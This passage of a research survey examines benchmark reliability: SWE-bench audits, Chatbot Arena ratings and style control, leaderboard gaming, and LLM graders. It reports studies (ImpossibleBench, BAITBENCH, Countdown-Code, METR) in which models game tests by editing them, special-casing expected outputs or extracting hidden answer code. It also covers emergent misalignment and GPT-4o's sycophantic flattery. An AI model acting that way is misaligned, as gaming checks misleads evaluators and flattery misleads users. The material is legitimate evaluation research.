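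The main evidence for a gap between reaching correct answers and proving them is that o3's score fell by almost 30% when judges required valid proofs for the same problems. DeepSeek's account adds direct evidence from a developer, since its researchers changed the reward because the old one couldn't check the reasoning behind an answer. They also found that a model which wrote and reviewed a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. Final-answer rewards give a model little reason to learn to find faults in its own proofs.

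It is also reasonable to think that training on final answers gives models a foundation for writing proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% in the same comparison, so a model can do well on final answers and still give sound arguments. DeepSeek drew its first proofs from a reasoning model that it had not optimised for proofs, and it built the verifier on a model already trained on mathematics and programming solutions. The recent successes of general-purpose models are weaker evidence, because their developers may have trained them on proofs too.

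The two explanations are compatible if final-answer training mostly helps a model find a solution and training on graded proofs mostly helps it justify that solution. This seems the most likely account, but none of these studies tests it directly. To test it, researchers would have to give final-answer training to only one of two copies of a base model, then train both on graded proofs with equal compute. They would also need to hold test-time search constant, since it raised SU-01's scores by 14 and 20 points.

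## Code graded by unit tests: SWE-bench

Automatic grading can be more thorough for code than for final answers, because a grader can run a program and check what it does. A unit test calls one part of a program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. HumanEval applies such tests to short, self-contained functions, while SWE-bench applies them to changes in real software projects. Scores on a revised version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

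### From a bug report to a task

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, which contains a proposed change to the code, called a patch, and usually new tests. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it if they approve.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses resolved issues from 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the original fix. The second set passes both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The model gets one point if every test passes and zero otherwise.

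Many of the original tasks were unfair tests of models. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three independently reviewing each task. In August 2024, it released 500 of the reviewed tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

### One function and three tests

Suppose an issue asks for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and a model writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
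    return year % 4 == 0
```

The leap-year function returns "true" if the year is divisible by 4. It would pass hidden tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, even though it is wrong for 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. A test for 1900 would have caught the mistake.

Another model might write the correct rule but paste it into six files. The tests would pass, but a maintainer would probably reject the patch, because anyone who later changed the rule would have to find all six copies. More tests of this kind would not reveal the duplication, since the code already gives the right answers.

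A third model might write the correct rule once, in the right place, and name the function `leap_year`. The issue didn't specify a name, but the tests call `is_leap`, so they all fail. If a developer used these tests as a reward, training would encourage the first two patches and discourage the third.

### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

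In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One issue asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests required a function called `get_annotation`. Many correct patches failed because the issue never gave that name. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked work outside the described task. A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

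The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which its model kept failing. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining failures were weak evidence about ability.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for, and in its chain of thought the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original patch or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Contamination is especially harmful when tests are too specific, because a model that remembers the original patch can pass tests that a model solving the problem afresh will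 fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The public set of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' pass rate on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

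An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for two further reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Many had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. Others had tests so sparse that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents identified this last problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4%.

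Excluding tasks with sparse tests, the agents found flaws that could make correct code fail in about 23% of the benchmark, and the engineers found them in about 25%. A model that passed only the remaining tasks would score 75% to 77%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the flawed tasks, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirements or by knowing or finding the original patch. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes.

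OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. But the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. One problem is that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, and they have no reason to make those tests accept every other good solution.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

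METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the tests written by the projects' own programmers in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none of them ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make one of the four ready, compared with 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do such a task from scratch. So even the rejected patches could have saved some work.

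A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

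After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 points lower on average than their benchmark scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the fault. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on ability, because the models had only one attempt and could not respond to feedback as a human programmer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

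The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be true, because OpenAI had selected the problems that o3 kept failing. A test that could reject correct code may also have rejected only bad patches.

The gap may exist because developers train models to pass tests and neglect everything else. METR suggested in 2025 that models trained with automatic rewards might do better on work that a program can score, but neither study examined how the models had been trained. In the second study, the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, so Anthropic evidently improved something that SWE-bench doesn't score.

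### Tests that contradict the instructions

A model can also pass tests by exploiting them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by altering the tests in two programming benchmarks so that no solution that followed the specification could pass. If the specification implies that *f*(2) is 4, the altered test might require 5. The researchers told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a contradiction, so any pass meant the model had violated these instructions.

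GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks, but 2.9% of the altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases as exceptions or interfered with how results were compared.

These rates depend heavily on the conditions. The table covers a second version of the tasks, in which the researchers kept each original test and added one that contradicted it.

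| Change in conditions | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Much of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore seems to have occurred because they had no other accepted way to finish. The option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't offer this option, so a model that correctly reports a contradiction scores zero, just as a model that admits ignorance does under binary grading.

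Zhong and colleagues let models read and edit the tests, which SWE-bench does not. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the unaltered tasks fell too. The high cheating rates are therefore more relevant to everyday programming, where the tests are usually visible, than to SWE-bench scores.

### An optional shortcut

On an impossible task, a model must either fail or cheat. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut they could ignore. An agent had to write a program that makes predictions, and could check its score on a public test set any number of times. The researchers also kept a hidden test set on which the shortcut didn't work.

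In one task, the records come from different sources, which could be devices. Suppose the other data predict a reading of 10, but one device always reads 3 higher. An agent can look up that device's earlier readings and predict 13. This works on the public test set, which contains the same devices as the training data, but not on the hidden set, where all the devices are new. The agent could instead use only the relationship that holds for every device.

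Two language models judged the runs of seven agents and classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the device task, 72.5% on a task whose test records had near-copies in the training data, and 16.3% on a third task, where the correct labels were set by coin flip, so an honest agent could do no better than chance. A third judge, from a model family that was not among the agents, put the overall rate at 59.5%.

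The basic instructions asked for the best possible public score, so using the shortcut could count as doing what the researchers asked. But in half of the runs they added a rule against exploiting leaks and overlaps in the data, and the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. Its rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points. The stricter instructions in *ImpossibleBench* worked much better for GPT-5 on short problems, perhaps because they specified exactly what to do when the model found a fault. The tasks and models were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

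### What training against tests teaches

These two benchmarks measure finished models, so they can't establish that training caused the cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment on an arithmetic game. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, such as making 38 from 3, 5 and 7 with 5 × 7 + 3. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem or by changing one of the files. The researchers also checked the arithmetic separately but did not use that result in training.

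Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the same loophole was available to them.

In the next experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, and o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these without being asked to. After reinforcement learning, two models that had not learned to cheat before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each cheated in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat, so the effect depends on the model.

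The habit carried over to HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests for each problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had cheated in the arithmetic game by changing files, but on HumanEval they copied the expected results into their code, so they seem to have learned a general tendency to exploit tests. A language model identified the cheating, and its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with people's.

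Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero, and the model then solved about 78% of the arithmetic problems honestly, more than under any other remedy. The largest penalty for cheating during reinforcement learning reduced the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Prompts that forbade changes to the tests also suppressed cheating, but the model solved far fewer problems honestly, and under the stricter of the two prompts it solved none.

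Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found a similar effect in a larger model from a different family. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, they trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments with loopholes. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench part of *ImpossibleBench*, but only slightly on the SWE-bench part. Copies that had first learned written principles, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on the programming tasks.

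Developers encounter the same problem when they train models. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a new AI system, describes 305 fixes to 114 repositories of training environments during a single run. Some environments revealed the answers, and others contained tasks with missing instructions. Several drew their tasks from the history of real projects, as SWE-bench does, so the report is direct evidence that developers use this format for training as well as testing.

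### Spread to other misconduct

Learning to cheat on tests might also make a model behave badly in situations that have nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It first became known from models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user. These models also lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies whether reward hacking has the same effect. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and trained a control model on a version of the problems without the loopholes. They also tried to prevent emergent misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not work.

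In another approach, inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that an unwanted behaviour, such as exploiting a test, is allowed. The model can then learn to cheat as a way of following instructions, which makes it less likely to become dishonest in general. The developer removes the permission after training.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirms that inoculation prompting prevents misconduct on standard test questions. But the misconduct returned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. It was less frequent when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models.

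Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. When 20% of GPT-4.1's fine-tuning examples contained insecure code, at most 2.1% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the figure was 31.2%. A model can therefore look safe on a standard test and still give misaligned answers in a format that resembles its training data.

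Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on examples they knew were bad, so their results apply only indirectly to models that discover exploits through reinforcement learning. They still consider the remedies useful, because misconduct became rarer even when the cues were present.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also affects how evaluators measure ability. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

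Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the four tasks, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. The same behaviour can therefore put the model below, at or above the 50% threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained these estimates:

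| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's ability. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks without data, and the suite already had few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

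Counting cheating as failure gives a reasonable estimate of how much honest work a user can expect, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success treats an exploit as the requested work. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, although a horizon of 270 hours would have suggested it was.

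### Why developers still use tests

Despite these faults, unit tests check code much better than a text comparison with a reference answer does. Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, and a text comparison would reject almost all of them. Tests accept any code that behaves as required, and developers can add cases when they discover a gap, as with the year 1900. METR says it isn't claiming that SWE-bench has no signal or that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

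Models have also improved on measures of programming ability other than SWE-bench scores. In METR's study, maintainers accepted more patches from newer models, although acceptance may have risen more slowly than the benchmark scores. This measure still depended partly on the tests, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed them. Time horizons have also grown. In 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about one hour, using an earlier version of its task suite. GPT-5.6 Sol's reached 11.3 hours, even with every detected exploit counted as a failure.

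Higher scores don't guarantee a matching gain in productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of the reason may be that maintainers can reject a patch that passes the tests.

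## Chat models ranked by human votes: Chatbot Arena

Many chatbot requests, such as for a wedding speech or advice about a quarrel, have no answer key or unit tests. Chatbot Arena, a public website created in 2023, lets users grade the answers. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway the voter.

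The site later changed its name to LMArena, and then to Arena in January 2026. It now has leaderboards for images, video, web development and search as well as chat.

### From votes to ratings

A ranking by share of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. It gives each model *i* a positive strength *w*ᵢ and assumes that

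*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, with no ties. The strengths that fit these votes best have a ratio of 64 to 36, or about 1.78. Ratings use a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(*w*_A / *w*_B)

A's rating is therefore 100 points higher than B's. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win only 51.4% of its battles against the lower-rated model, so neighbours on the leaderboard can be almost evenly matched.

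The formula can also compare models that haven't been paired in a battle. If A wins two battles for every loss against B, and B wins three for every loss against C, then A should win six for every loss against C, or 86% of the time. With hundreds of models, a program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

### Length, lists and other influences on voters

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, reached the top three on Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examines individual battles and reports that GPT-4o-mini often used lists and line breaks, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests.

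The site's operators then developed a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add the style of the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation as a separate variable:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*))

Here *β* is the natural logarithm of a model's strength, *z* measures how the two answers differ in style, and *γ*, which the program estimates from the votes, is the effect of that difference on voters. Without the term *γz*, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a *z* of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

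Suppose two models are equally strong, A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, and *γ* is 1. Then *z* is 0.5, and A wins 62% of the votes. The ordinary formula would put A 87 points ahead, whereas style control attributes the whole lead to length. The program can separate strength from length only because the relative length of the answers varies from battle to battle.

When Li and colleagues controlled for response length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

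These estimates come from ordinary votes, not from an experiment in which people judged the same content at different lengths. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case style control would remove credit the model deserved. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the method to emojis and emotional tone, and includes the same warning.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that the site chose the ordinary formula for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there, which implies that the chat leaderboard used style control by default. In May 2026 the operators began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into battles. They found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.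 The rating formula now includes a variable for each bias.

### Picking the best of many variants

Style control corrects ratings after the vote, but developers can also prepare their models for the vote itself. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the paper discloses this connection.

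"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score they liked best. It counted the private variants tested between January and March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

As with checkpoints, the top variant may have scored highest by luck or because voters prefer it. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in true strength, and testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. Elsewhere the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match. Arena replied that the effect was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in.

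Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, describes a simulation of identical submissions, in which any gain must be luck. It objects that the larger estimate depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants to differ. This criticism of the estimate is fair, but real variants do differ, and new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from voters' actual preferences. Arena considers that advantage legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument works only if the variant that wins the most votes is also the best for other purposes.

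Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site itself, submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the two scores are consistent. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model received 1059 and 1097. That gap predicts only a 55% win rate for the higher-rated version, but nine models ranked between the two.

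Arena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants privately. Since September 2025, the site has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after the release. This removes the benefit of a lucky score in private testing, but developers can still gain an advantage by choosing the variant voters like most.

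Removing old models can also distort ratings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 88% of the models with public parameters and 80% of the proprietary ones. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In one of their simulations, model D usually lost to model B on one kind of task but usually beat it on another. When D was removed before the second kind became common, its rating stayed too low, and the other models' rankings changed too.

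### Training on Arena's prompts

Each battle sends a visitor's prompt to the companies whose models answer it, so frequent participants collect a lot of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 models with public parameters shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared another 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama. But the paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open.

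Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones because visitors often ask similar things. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to Cohere. Removing duplicates eliminated about 20% of them on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data could help, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere base model, each for 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

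They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better one. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

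The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as a relative gain of 112%. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. The researchers hadn't tuned the training settings, so a developer with more data and more attempts might gain more.

None of this improvement carried over to MMLU, but the evidence that Arena data harmed MMLU scores is weak. The copy trained on 70% Arena data scored only 0.6 points below the copy trained on none, a difference small enough to be chance. The drop of 2.1 points at 30% is harder to dismiss, but if Arena data were harmful, the 70% copy should have done even worse.

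MMLU is also a limited test of transfer, because practice in conversation wouldn't obviously teach a model more chemistry or law. A more informative comparison would use open-ended requests from people who don't visit Arena. Without one, the experiment can't show whether a model has become more helpful in conversation or has adapted to the preferences of Arena users or GPT-4o.

Arena's main objection was that no person voted in this experiment, so its results are not certain to apply to Arena ratings. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and a model trained on Arena conversations might do better with GPT-4o as the grader than with human voters, especially since model graders can have their own bias toward long answers.

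Developers can also use votes as a reward. They fit the Bradley–Terry formula to individual answers instead of whole models, and train a second model to predict the strength of answers that nobody has voted on. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes this from rating a fixed list of chatbots, which the formula fits more naturally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says companies probably exploit their Arena data, but its evidence covers only their access to the data, not how they used it.

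### The Llama 4 model that voters saw

More direct evidence that a developer tuned a model for votes came in April 2025, when Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of it. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that rating put Maverick ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then found that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

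The site's operators confirmed this in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). They described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the released version to the site.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd by April 12 and describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted. The difference between the two versions may have been smaller than the rank suggests, because many models had nearly equal scores. The Decoder notes that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

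Both versions carried the Maverick name, so much of the gap probably came from how Meta had tuned them for conversation. But Meta released the less popular version, so the episode offers little evidence about how optimising for votes affects the models people use. Meta may have judged the popular version less suitable as a product, although the announcement doesn't explain the choice.

The rules at the time did not specifically forbid custom variants, as heise online points out. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, is stricter. A company that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the released one. If the two turn out to differ, the site removes the score until it can test the public version.

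### When user feedback became a reward

In the same month, in an episode that did not involve Arena, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. The episode concerned the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers, a training signal that resembles a vote.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

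An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting could have this effect. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer:

| Answer | Main reward | User feedback | Total, weighted 60:40 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With the first weighting, training encourages honest criticism. With the second, it encourages flattery, although neither signal has changed its verdict on either answer. GRPO would amplify the effect, since with only these two attempts the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. (OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.)

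OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of signal. In a small trial, users' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use were favourable. Results on the company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it. The rollout began on April 24, and four days later the company started to restore the previous version.

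In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

OpenAI's account is unusually direct evidence about a reward in a commercial product, and the company had little to gain from admitting the mistake. But the account is an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so it is not known how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The company promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

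### What votes can capture

The site's operators favour voting because they see a chatbot's purpose as satisfying the person using it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Even Singh and colleagues agree that multiple-choice exams had failed to reflect the open-ended ways people use these models. Someone who asks for a more tactful email can tell whether the result will do, but an exam would have difficulty measuring that. *Chatbot Arena* also found good agreement between visitors' votes and experts' judgements.

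Voters are less reliable on subjects they don't know. A person trying to understand a medical result may be unable to tell which of two confident explanations is correct, and may choose the clearer or more reassuring one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) suggests that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long and consequential tasks. Its main evidence, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it documents private testing and unequal access to data but does not measure persuasion.

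Singh and colleagues say that Arena's voters are also disproportionately software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 prompts that contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most work with long documents.

BullshitBench, a 2026 benchmark on Arena's site, measures something close to sycophancy: whether models object to questions with nonsensical premises or answer as if the premises made sense. Arena reports that the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models. This range suggests that competing for votes doesn't force every developer to build an agreeable model. Establishing whether training on preferences makes models more agreeable would take a controlled comparison of copies trained with and without a preference reward.

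Arena has begun to supplement votes with records of what happens during a task. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval or have to ask again. These signals also need careful scoring rules. Until September 30, the "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got the task right the first time earned nothing. The operators now count every turn of the conversation they can judge.

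## Language models as graders: accuracy, biases and statistical limits

Votes like Arena's take too long to collect for every new version of a model, whereas a language model can grade thousands of answers overnight. Many benchmarks with open-ended questions therefore use a language model as the grader, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that developers also use such graders in training.

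Simpler programs are a poor substitute for language models as graders. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "The treaty failed because Congress refused to ratify it." Replacing "refused" with "agreed" makes the answer wrong, but it still shares eight of the nine words. "Lawmakers withheld approval" is right but shares none. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes these measures as ineffective for open-ended questions, and writing fixed rules that did better would be extremely hard.

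### Three ways to use a model as a grader

In pairwise comparison, the grader receives a question with two answers and chooses the better one or declares a tie. A typical prompt, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), instructs the grader to give a short explanation and a verdict, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Doubling the number of models from 20 to 40 raises the number of pairs to compare from 190 to 780.

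In single-answer grading, the grader scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10, or marks it right or wrong. With many models, this requires fewer gradings than comparing answers in pairs, but the scores may miss small differences and may shift if the grader changes. Graders can also favour particular numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tests corrections for this bias on several tasks, including rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. On that task, one correction raised a Llama model's rank correlation with the correct ratings from 0.07 to 0.47, but hardly changed a Qwen model's, which was already 0.82.

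In reference-based grading, the grader also receives a correct answer and checks the response against it, as in answer matching.

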